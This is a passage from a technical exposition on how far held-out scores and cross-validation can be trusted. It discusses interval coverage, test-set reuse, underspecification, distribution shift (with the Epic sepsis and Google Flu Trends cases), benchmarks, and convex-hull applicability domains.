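4. Estimate that noise from the spread of the losses in the fold, divided by the fold's size, and subtract it.
5. Repeat for every fold and many reshufflings, and average.

After a small adjustment for sample size, the result estimates the mean squared difference between the score and $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$. The square root of this estimate replaces the usual standard error. In a fuller comparison with 90 observations and 1,000 features, the usual intervals missed 28% of the time. The nested intervals missed 13% of the time and were 1.53 times as wide.

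The main drawback is computation. With ten folds, one pass takes 100 fits, and the simulations repeated the splitting 200 times. The intervals reflect the larger uncertainty, but they do not make the score a better estimate of a particular model's error, because the theorem about independence still applies.

The bootstrap is not always safer. Park and Lee prove that for logistic models with many predictors and weak signals, the coverage of one published type of bootstrap interval can tend to zero, so with enough data the interval almost always misses the true error. Their own method adjusts the scores of a single fit without resampling. In most of their simulations with normally distributed predictors, its intervals contained the true error about as often as they should.

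### Stability and the number of folds

Theorists have looked for conditions under which the ordinary interval becomes valid as the data grow. Most of these conditions require *stability*, meaning that removing or replacing a few training examples hardly changes the fitted function's losses. Validity also depends on which quantity the interval is meant to cover. According to O'Connell and Speiser, one group of results concerns the expected performance of the learning method, while another concerns the average error of the K functions fitted in a particular run. An interval can be valid for the average error of those K functions but too narrow for the method's expected performance.

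In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) split the mean squared error of cross-validation into parts. When the risk of the fitted function varies little between samples, two parts dominate: the gap between the average risk of the K fold functions and the risk of the function fitted to all the data, and the covariance between folds. Using more folds helps reduce the gap, since each function is then fitted to nearly all the data, but it can increase the covariance. They give an example of each extreme and conclude that no number of folds is best for every method.

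The example with the bad covariance uses a very simple learning method, which ignores the inputs and always predicts the more common label in the training data. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, so that every prediction has a true error rate of exactly 50%. If a sample of 100 contains 50 heads and 50 tails, leave-one-out cross-validation gives an error estimate of 100%. Holding out a head leaves a majority of tails, so the method wrongly predicts tails, and holding out a tail makes it wrongly predict heads. An exact tie has a probability of about 8%, which is enough to make the mean squared error of leave-one-out about nine times that of a fresh test set of 100 examples.

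*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026), by the same three authors, turns this example into a general limit. For any method that chooses the function with the lowest training error from a family of at least two classifiers, there is a distribution of the data for which the $K$-fold cross-validated score has a mean squared error of order at least $\sqrt K/n$. An independent test set of $n$ examples achieves order $1/n$. When the labels are coin tosses, the paper's formula for large samples gives cross-validation a mean squared error about 1.6 times that of the independent test set if there are two folds, 2.0 times if there are five and 2.4 times if there are ten. The paper also reports mistakes in two earlier theorems about stability, published in 1997 and 2011.

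This seems to contradict O'Connell and Speiser, who found that the variance of K-fold barely depends on K and that leave-one-out often has the least. But their approximation requires the joint effects of several examples to be small. Coin-toss labels violate this requirement, because no single label shifts the expected score and nearly all the variance comes from combinations of labels that happen to produce a near tie. Nachum and colleagues' limit is a worst case over all distributions, and most real data sets have more signal than a coin toss. There is still reason to be wary of leave-one-out when a method switches abruptly between two very different functions.

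### Comparing two models

Developers often care more about which of two models is better than about the error itself. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) show in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that the interval for the difference between two models' errors can be wrong even when the interval for each model is right. This can happen even when both models are tested on the same folds, which seems safer than judging each alone because a difficult fold affects both.

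Their criterion is a ratio,

$$r = \frac{n\,\gamma}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the mean squared change in the loss on a test example from replacing one of the $n$ training examples, after subtracting any change in the average loss. The denominator $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the expected loss across test examples. In 2020, they and a fourth author had proved that the usual interval is valid for large samples if $r$ tends to zero. For a comparison of two models, the difference between their losses replaces the loss.

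They apply this to the Lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets small coefficients exactly to zero. For a single Lasso fit, $\sigma^2$ converges to a constant and $r$ tends to zero. For a comparison between two Lasso fits with slightly different penalties, the problem gets worse with more data. The fits become nearly identical as the data grow, and $\sigma^2$ shrinks like $1/n^2$. The instability $\gamma$ shrinks no faster than $1/n^{2.5}$, so $r$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$.

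The slow decline of $\gamma$ comes from inputs with no true effect, whose estimated coefficients are close to the cut-off. Replacing one example moves such an estimate across the cut-off with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$. When that happens, the difference between the two fits changes by order $1/n$, which is as large as the difference itself. Squaring the change and multiplying by the probability gives $1/n^{2.5}$.

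In simulations with ten inputs, six of them irrelevant, the intervals for the difference stayed too narrow even with 100,000 examples. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, did not have this problem. The paper makes no claim about other methods, so someone comparing two neural networks can't tell from it whether their interval will be too narrow.

A cautious alternative is to compute a 97.5% interval for each model's error and find the smallest and largest differences the two intervals allow. If the intervals are 17% to 21% for model A and 18% to 22% for model B, then B's error minus A's lies between −3 and +5 percentage points with at least 95% confidence. The combined interval is valid whenever the separate intervals are, but it is often much too wide because the method doesn't account for how both models tend to err on the same examples.

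### A fixed model and a fresh test set

The calculation is much easier if the model is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Let $m$ be the number of test examples, drawn independently from $P$, and suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1. Let $\hat e$ be the average test loss and $R$ the model's risk. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\hat e - R > \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-sm\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sm(\hat e - R)}\big].$$

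Since the losses are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of $m$ factors, one for each test example. Hoeffding's lemma says that each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. Choosing $s = 4\varepsilon$ makes the bound as small as possible, namely $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so

$$\Pr\big(|\hat e - R| > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

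Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 test examples, the bound is plus or minus 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. It holds for any model and any distribution, so it is often wider than necessary. For a model with a measured error of 5%, the usual normal approximation gives plus or minus 0.4 points.

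If a team fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples, the probability that at least one of the estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most 1,000 times the probability for a single model. Replacing $\ln 40$ by $\ln 40{,}000$ gives a margin of 2.3 points, less than double the margin for one model. This margin covers all 1,000 models at once, including whichever scored best.

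### Reusing the test set

The words "in advance" are essential. Schmidt (2025) points out in *Testing for Overfitting* that when developers choose a model's settings by their held-out score, the model depends on the test examples. Its losses on them are then no longer independent draws with mean $R$, so the derivation fails at the step that turns the expectation into a product.

The damage can be far greater than 2.3 points. For example, suppose a test set has 10,000 examples from two equally common classes, and 1,000 functions each label inputs by an arbitrary rule unrelated to the truth. Their test accuracies scatter around 50%, typically half a point above or below. If we reverse the answers of every function that scored below 50%, the voters average about 50.4% on the test set. A majority vote of all 1,000 is then right on about 60% of the test examples, but still on only half of new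 data.

The final vote depends on 1,000 "above" or "below" answers from the test set, so there were $2^{1000}$ possible final functions. A bound that covers all of them has a margin of 19 points. The margin grows quickly because each answer influences what the analyst does next. The same problem affects a team that adjusts its model after every test result, though the team would usually exploit the test set less efficiently.

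One way to limit the damage is to reveal less about the held-out data. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder (2015), a competition leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the best earlier one by a clear margin. For most submissions, the entrant learns only that the score did not clear that margin. The reusable hold-out of Dwork and colleagues (2015) lets the analyst query the held-out data only through an algorithm that adds noise to its answers. The three-way split is simpler, but it works only if nobody uses the third part until the model is final.

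Researchers have tested many models on the same public collections of labelled photographs, such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both and ran existing classifiers on them. The scores fell, but the rankings largely held, and they did not attribute the fall to repeated use of the old test sets. If developers had mainly been fitting accidents of the old test images, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most and slipped down the rankings. A difference between the old and new images more easily explains a fall that most models share.

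## What the score leaves open about a new input

Even a very precise held-out score doesn't establish whether the function works on a particular new input. Two functions can get identical scores on all data from $P$, the distribution that supplied the examples, and still give different outputs for that input.

### Functions that no test on the data can separate

A short argument shows why:

1. Let $S$ be a set that contains every input $P$ can produce, so that $P(S) = 1$.
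2. Take the learned function $f$, and define a second function $g$ that gives the same outputs as $f$ on $S$ and any outputs whatever elsewhere.
3. Every example from $P$ lies in $S$, so $f$ and $g$ have the same loss on every training example and every held-out example.
4. Any test that looks only at outputs on data from $P$ must therefore reach the same verdict on both. Ten times as much data gives ten times as many identical losses.
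5. Suppose the inputs in use come from a distribution $Q$ that puts a share $q$ of its mass outside $S$. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risks of $f$ and $g$ under $Q$ can differ by as much as $q$.

For example, a hospital may have trained and tested a model only on chest X-rays of adults. Two possible models could agree on every adult X-ray, while one reads children's X-rays correctly and the other calls every child healthy. No number of adult X-rays will show which of the two the hospital has.

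A learned function may still work outside $S$. An engineer who fits the law of falling bodies to drops of one to ten metres can sensibly use it at eleven. But her confidence comes from physics, or from an assumption that nothing changes abruptly at ten metres, and the held-out drops can't supply either. She could also get evidence by dropping something from eleven metres, which means collecting data from $Q$.

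### A region that the test set misses

Often $P$ does produce the troublesome inputs, but very rarely. Suppose a function errs on 1% of ordinary inputs and on every input in a region $A$, which holds one input in 10,000. Its risk is

$$R_P(f) = 0.9999 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 \times 1 \approx 1.01\%.$$

The developer tests it on 10,000 examples. The chance that none of them falls in $A$ is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

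In the other 63% of cases, the test set usually contains one or two inputs from $A$, but they hardly help. Each adds 0.01 percentage points to the measured error, which varies by about 0.1 points by chance. The developer would have to go through about a hundred errors one by one and notice that one of them had a different cause.

Now a specialist clinic adopts the function, and 20% of its patients belong to $A$. The error rate becomes

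$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 20.8\%.$$

Nothing about the function has changed, and the original score of about 1% was correct.

Enlarging the test set helps slowly. The developer needs about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one from $A$, and a million to get about a hundred, which would be enough to measure the error there. Measuring it also requires knowing which region to look at. If the input space contains 1,000 separate regions of this size, a test set of 10,000 will have no examples from about 370 of them. The function may work well in most of those, but the test provides no evidence either way.

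### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that ordinary training sometimes returns functions like $g$, even though nobody builds them on purpose. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many functions with nearly the same held-out score. This is a problem when those functions behave differently on other distributions.

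Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ as well as it fits $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$, but infections peak at about 1.5% of the population with the first pair and about 30% with the second. Holding out some of the early days can't distinguish the pairs, because both predict those days equally well. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure happened to start, even though the model had exactly the right form.

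D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a large network commonly used to classify images, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet images, on badly corrupted versions of the same images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

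| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The networks' accuracy varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on any of the corruptions. On average, two networks gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

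The table also shows the limits of this explanation. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, while the standard deviation across the 50 networks was only 2.4 points. Most of the fall was common to all the networks, so a different seed would not have prevented it.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "structural failure" for a defect that every copy shares because it improves performance on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict the diagnosis, so the best possible function for that data has to use them, and retraining will reproduce the defect. In an underspecified case, a harmless function with the same score exists, and training may or may not produce it.

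The medical results are less dramatic than those for the pixelated images. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from four camera types in the training data. Their AUCs varied more on a fifth, new type, and sampling noise was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007) even with only 287 images from that type. For a model of skin conditions, the variation between copies on particular skin types was mostly consistent with noise, with weak evidence of a real difference for one type.

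D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests* to find such differences. A tester can score the model separately on each subgroup, collect data from a deliberately different source, or change individual inputs in ways that should leave the answer the same. These tests provide evidence that a held-out score can't, but only about the changes the tester thought to try.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

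Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance level, from studies at three sites.

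*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. By these figures, only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

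Michigan was not an outlier. The meta-analysis pooled three external studies, one covering nine hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs across sites from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Different patients are not the only possible explanation for this, because the correct answers also differed. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria for whether and when it began. A member of the team says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, a possible source of leakage.

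Epic released a second version in 2022, and the evidence on it is more encouraging. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new model's AUC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. The first version's AUC at the same sites was between 0.65 and 0.84. Each site had adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it, so these figures don't show how the model performs at a hospital that skips this step.

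Even with good AUCs, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed between hospitals. It was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. The AUC also depended on the unit of averaging. The model issues a prediction every 15 minutes during an encounter. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the AUC was 0.90 when each encounter counted once, but 0.76 when each prediction counted separately and the outcome was sepsis at any later point in the stay.

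The new version does have one written condition on its inputs. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this rule, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The AUCs above do not apply to those patients.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using the frequency of web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the actual figures one to two weeks late, so a good estimate would have been useful. Google's engineers took the 50 million most common searches and selected the 45 whose frequency best matched the CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007.

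Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with ten seasons of official data. Nationally, R² was 0.91 in the years used for fitting and 0.64 afterwards. For New York it fell from 0.89 to 0.03. When a new flu virus spread in the spring of 2009, the model detected about 3% of the excess illness that the CDC recorded. Google revised the model that autumn using data from the pandemic, but the revised version overestimated flu-like illness at the peak of the 2012/13 season, putting it at 10.6% of doctor visits when the true figure was 6.1%.

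The spring wave is a real-world example of two functions that agree on $P$. Searches people make because they have flu and searches they make because it is winter both rise and fall with ordinary flu seasons, so held-out weeks from earlier winters could not have distinguished them. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) concludes that the original model was detecting winter as well as flu. Google's engineers had already removed some terms by hand, including searches about high-school basketball, a winter sport. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) points out that the 2009 pandemic was the first chance to test the model on an outbreak outside the usual season.

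The later overestimates probably had a different cause. Google had changed its search engine to suggest flu treatments and possible diagnoses, which may have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and the CDC's figures from three weeks earlier were closer to the current week's flu levels than Google's estimates were. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

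Judging the model by correlation concealed some of this. R² between the weekly estimates and the official figures was 0.90 in the 2012/13 season because the two series rose and fell together, even though the estimates were far too high.

### Whether cross-validation can ever be enough

Keevers cites the flu failure in arguing that cross-validation is not enough to validate a model. Cross-validation checks whether the model is consistent with the data, but it can't check the data themselves. If psychiatrists later merge two diagnoses into one spectrum, a model that accurately reproduced the old labels becomes a poor one even though its outputs haven't changed. If an income data set contains only men, testing on held-out men can't show how well the model predicts women's incomes. A trading strategy can look profitable on past prices, but using it would move prices, and the historical data don't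 include that effect.

He also describes a case in which two models with equally good scores lead to opposite decisions. In a field trial, all the fertilised plots are sunny and all the unfertilised ones are shaded. One model attributes the higher yield to sunlight and another attributes it to fertiliser, and both predict held-out plots well. A farmer deciding whether to fertilise a shaded field needs to know which is right. A few fertilised plots in the shade would settle it, but more plots with the same layout would not.

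Keevers thinks cross-validation works well for structured problems with an objective measure of success, such as chess and go. The rules of these games don't change, everyone agrees on who won, and a developer can generate as many new games as needed. For most other problems, he recommends restricting a model to situations where someone has validated it and monitoring its performance after release.

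Even in go, an agreed measure of success isn't sufficient when someone else can select the inputs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest go programs. The opponent was not a strong player in general, but it won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged badly. The rules and the measure of success stayed the same, and only the distribution of positions changed, because the opponent was choosing them.

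### When accuracy does carry over

Real changes of distribution often do less harm than the indistinguishability argument allows. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on the original distribution with their accuracy on a shifted one in *Accuracy on the Line*. They used several variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, photographs of wildlife and a synthetic task about the positions of objects. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across different architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training. The stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found on rebuilt test sets fit this pattern.

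The model with the best held-out score will often also be the best under distribution shift. This helps developers choose among models when they have no data from the new distribution, since they have little else to go on.

This finding is compatible with the underspecification experiments. Miller and colleagues compared models with very different accuracies, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 all scored within a fraction of a point of each other. A strong trend over a wide range is little help in predicting which of 50 nearly equal models will do best. The correlation can also be perfect even when every model loses 30 points of accuracy. To find out how many points a model will lose, someone has to label data from the new distribution.

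The correlation doesn't always hold, either. Miller and colleagues themselves found it weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2023) found real data sets on which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution did worse on the shifted one. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because they selected too narrow a range of models. Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant input features can also reverse the correlation, and that larger data sets don't necessarily fix this.

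Suppose a model that relies on the shape of the cells identifies tumours correctly 90% of the time at every hospital. A second model relies on the shade of the stain. It is correct 95% of the time at the hospital that supplied the data, because of how that hospital's laboratory works, and 50% of the time elsewhere. The second model has the higher held-out score, so choosing by that score selects the model that is 40 points less accurate at every other hospital.

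### Correcting the average by weighting

If the developer knows how the inputs in use will be distributed, they can correct the held-out average without collecting new labels. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the inputs under $P$ and $Q$. *Importance weighting* multiplies each held-out loss by the ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, so that inputs more common in use than in the data count for more:

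$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(x)\,L(y, f(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w(x_j)\,L(y_j, f(x_j)).$$

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) applied this to the held-out losses in each fold in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*.

The equation depends on two conditions. First, the relation between inputs and correct outputs must be the same under $P$ and $Q$. Changing the definition of sepsis violates this condition, and reweighting patients can't correct for the change. Second, $P$ must be able to produce every input that $Q$ produces. Where $p(x) = 0$ and $q(x) > 0$, the ratio is infinite, but no held-out example falls there to receive the weight, so the estimate omits those inputs with no sign that they are missing.

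Weighting is unreliable well before $p(x)$ reaches zero. In the example of the specialist clinic, region $A$ has 0.01% of the mass under $P$ and 20% under $Q$, so each test example in $A$ gets a weight of 2,000. The others get a weight of about 0.8. With 10,000 test examples, the estimated error depends almost entirely on how many happened to fall in $A$:

| Test examples in $A$ | Chance | Weighted estimate of the error |
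|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 37% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 18% | 40.8% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60.8% or more |

The true value is 20.8%, and the weighted estimate averages to this over all possible test sets, in agreement with the theory. But the most likely estimates include 0.8%, which is lower than the unweighted score. Reducing the standard deviation to two percentage points would take about a million examples from $P$, or about 400 labelled examples from the clinic.

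In practice the developer also has to estimate the weights, usually from unlabelled inputs, and the estimates are worst where data from $P$ are scarce. Weighting therefore suits moderate changes in the mix of familiar cases, such as a move to a hospital with older patients than the one that supplied the data.

### A bound on the error under shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a bound that doesn't require $P$ to cover $Q$. It applies to classification with the 0-or-1 loss. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the family of functions that training can return. The bound measures the difference between $P$ and $Q$ by how much it changes the rate at which two members of the family disagree:

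$$\Delta = \sup_{g,h \in \mathcal{F}} \Big| \Pr_P\big(g(x) \neq h(x)\big) - \Pr_Q\big(g(x) \neq h(x)\big) \Big|.$$

Let $h^*$ be the member of the family with the lowest total error on both distributions, and call that total $\lambda = R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$. Then for every $f$ in the family,

$$R_Q(f) \;\leq\; R_P(f) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. If $f$ is wrong on an input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_Q(f) \leq R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q(f \neq h^*)$.
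2. By the definition of $\Delta$, the rate of disagreement under $Q$ is at most $\Pr_P(f \neq h^*) + \Delta$.
3. If $f$ and $h^*$ disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. So $\Pr_P(f \neq h^*) \leq R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining the three inequalities gives the bound.

In the clinic example, suppose only the share of patients in $A$ changes and two functions in the family disagree exactly on $A$. Then $\Delta$ is 20% minus 0.01%. If some function in the family errs on only 1% of inputs both inside and outside $A$, $\lambda$ is at most 2%. The bound is then about 23%, close to the true error of 20.8%.

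The bound is rarely this informative. Estimating $\Delta$ requires unlabelled inputs from $Q$ and a family of functions with limited flexibility. A large network can usually represent two functions that agree on every input $P$ produces and disagree on every new one. If $Q$ produces only new inputs, $\Delta$ then equals 1 and the bound on the error exceeds 100%.

The term $\lambda$ is a deeper problem because it is small only if a single function in the family does well on both distributions, and nobody can check this without correct answers from $Q$. Developers often assume it because a person can read both the old images and the new ones. That argument is reasonable for a change of scanner but would be wrong for a change in what counts as a correct answer. Even when every term is small, the bound limits only the average error over $Q$, and guarantees for individual inputs have their own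 limits.

### Benchmarks without a stated population

The developers of a medical model can at least say which hospitals and years $P$ stands for. General-purpose language models accept any text, and people use them to write code, summarise contracts and ask about rashes. Developers report their performance on *benchmarks*, fixed collections of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmark creators typically write the questions or take them from exams and websites. The score is an average over those questions, but they are usually not a random sample from any population of uses, so there is no $P$ whose risk the score estimates.

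The choice of questions determines how much weight each subject gets, which can decide which model looks better. Suppose model A answers 90% of mathematics questions and 70% of legal questions correctly, while model B answers 80% and 85%. On a benchmark with 800 mathematics questions and 200 legal ones, A wins by 86% to 81%. A law firm whose requests have the opposite mix would find B ahead by 84% to 74%. Adding more questions in the same proportions would make the benchmark's result more precise but no more relevant to the firm.

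In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to check whether each one measured what it claimed to measure. About 27% used convenience sampling, meaning they used questions that were easy to obtain, such as those from existing exams. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many claimed to measure a broad ability such as reasoning without a clear or agreed definition of it. The paper recommends defining the ability first, then choosing tasks that represent it.

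Benchmark scores probably have some value for predicting performance in use, but a review of methods can't show how badly they predict it. Miller and colleagues found correlations between image distributions, which suggest that a model with much higher scores will often be better at other tasks too. But the evidence for that has to come from measurements on those tasks. The law firm can draw a random sample of its own past requests, have lawyers mark each model's answers, and compute the error rate. This gives a held-out score with a stated $P$, the requests the firm received in the sampled period. The firm will have to repeat the measurement when its staff start making different requests, which they may well do once they have a better model.

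## Measuring whether an input is close to the training data

A user who doesn't know the correct answer for a new input can't measure the function's error there, but can measure how far the input lies from the training data. An *applicability domain* is a region, defined by an explicit rule, in which someone claims that a model's predictions are reliable. Most of these rules accept inputs close to the training inputs, but they differ in their measure of closeness and their cutoff.

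### Feature ranges

The simplest method is to record the range of each feature in the training data and flag any input with a feature outside its range. This needs almost no computation and catches some common mistakes, such as a height entered in metres as 1.75 in a column of centimetres.

It becomes impractical when there are many features. Suppose a model has 100 independent features and the developer takes the central 99% range of each. A legitimate input, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, passes all 100 checks with probability

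$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the rule flags 63% of legitimate inputs. Using the full range from the smallest to the largest training value helps, but not enough. A new value falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones with probability $2/(n+1)$, so with 1,000 training examples the rule still flags about 18% of legitimate inputs. To pass 99% of them, each range would have to cover 99.99% of its feature's values, and locating such extreme limits takes tens of thousands of examples.

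The rule also misses unusual combinations of values. A patient who is 195 centimetres tall and weighs 45 kilograms may pass both checks even if every tall patient in the training data was heavy. In the digit classifier's training images, the central pixels take nearly every brightness from black to white, so a small picture of a shoe on a black background would probably pass too.

### The convex hull

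The convex hull takes combinations of feature values into account. It is the smallest convex set containing the training points, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. If all the tall patients are heavy, no weighted average of patients is both very tall and very light.

Computing the whole surface of the hull is infeasible with many features, but checking a single point doesn't require it. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, describe the check as a linear program. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training inputs and $z$ the new one. A solver looks for weights that satisfy

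$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i = z, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

The program has no objective to minimise. If the solver finds such weights, $z$ is inside the hull, and if it proves that none exist, $z$ is outside. The program printed in the paper omits the condition $w_i \ge 0$, without which the check would pass points far outside the data. With $d$ features, the program has $n$ unknown weights and $d+1$ equations.

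To measure how far a point $z$ is outside the convex hull, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, keeps the conditions on the weights but finds the weighted average closest to $z$ instead of requiring the average to equal $z$.

The hull is usable when there are few features and plenty of data. Alsafadi, Furlong and Wu (2024), in *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization*, applied it to nearly 25,000 measurements of critical heat flux in heated tubes, with five inputs, including the pressure and the tube's diameter. Critical heat flux is the rate of heating at which a surface stops passing heat efficiently to boiling water, and exceeding it can damage a nuclear reactor's fuel. Of 2,458 test points, 2,307 fell inside the hull of the training data and 151 fell outside.

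| Average of 20 neural networks | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error | 7.7% | 11.6% |
| Share of predictions off by more than 10% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

As expected, the error was higher outside the hull, but most predictions there were still good. Refusing to predict outside the hull would have prevented only about 53 of the roughly 640 errors above 10%, because nearly all the test points were inside. The 151 outside points also came from the same collection of experiments, so they are weak evidence of how large the error would be for a tube of a new shape.

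### Why nearly everything is outside the hull in high dimensions

Even in two dimensions, the hull can include regions with no data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, point out that the hull of points on a circle includes the whole empty interior. In high dimensions, the more serious problem is that the hull contains almost no new points. If there are more features than examples, the hull is flat, like a triangle in three-dimensional space, and a new point almost never falls on it.

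Even an enormous data set does not solve this. In a ball in 100 dimensions, half the volume lies more than 99.3% of the way from the centre to the surface. If a new point lies at exactly that distance, a flat cut through it, at right angles to the line from the centre, slices off a cap containing less than one part in $10^{95}$ of the ball's volume. Unless a training point falls in that cap, all the training points lie on the other side of the cut, and the new point is outside their hull.

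Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread uniformly over a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ training points tends to zero if

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about $10^{13}$ points. The number is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes the limit as $d$ grows and real data do not fill a ball uniformly. Balestriero and colleagues also state that the chance of a new point lying in the hull tends to one above the threshold, but this seems to misread the original theorem, which concerns whether any of the $N$ points lies in the hull of the others. That is far more likely than one particular new point lying in the hull. By the cap argument, the training set would need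 something like $10^{95}$ points for its hull to contain a typical new point.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in real images. They took ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and used random selections of 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 internal features in place of pixels. Of 100,000 test images, 90% fell inside the hull of a million training images with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Yousefzadeh reports that every test image in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, lies outside the hull of its training images. For CIFAR-10, this was still true when the pixels were replaced by the 64 features a network computed just before its final answer.

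### The dispute over interpolation and extrapolation

These results bear on an old explanation of learned functions, which is that they work by interpolating between the examples they have seen and fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation as predicting inside the convex hull of the training data. By that definition, image classifiers extrapolate on practically every new image and often classify it correctly. Balestriero and colleagues therefore conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate poor performance.

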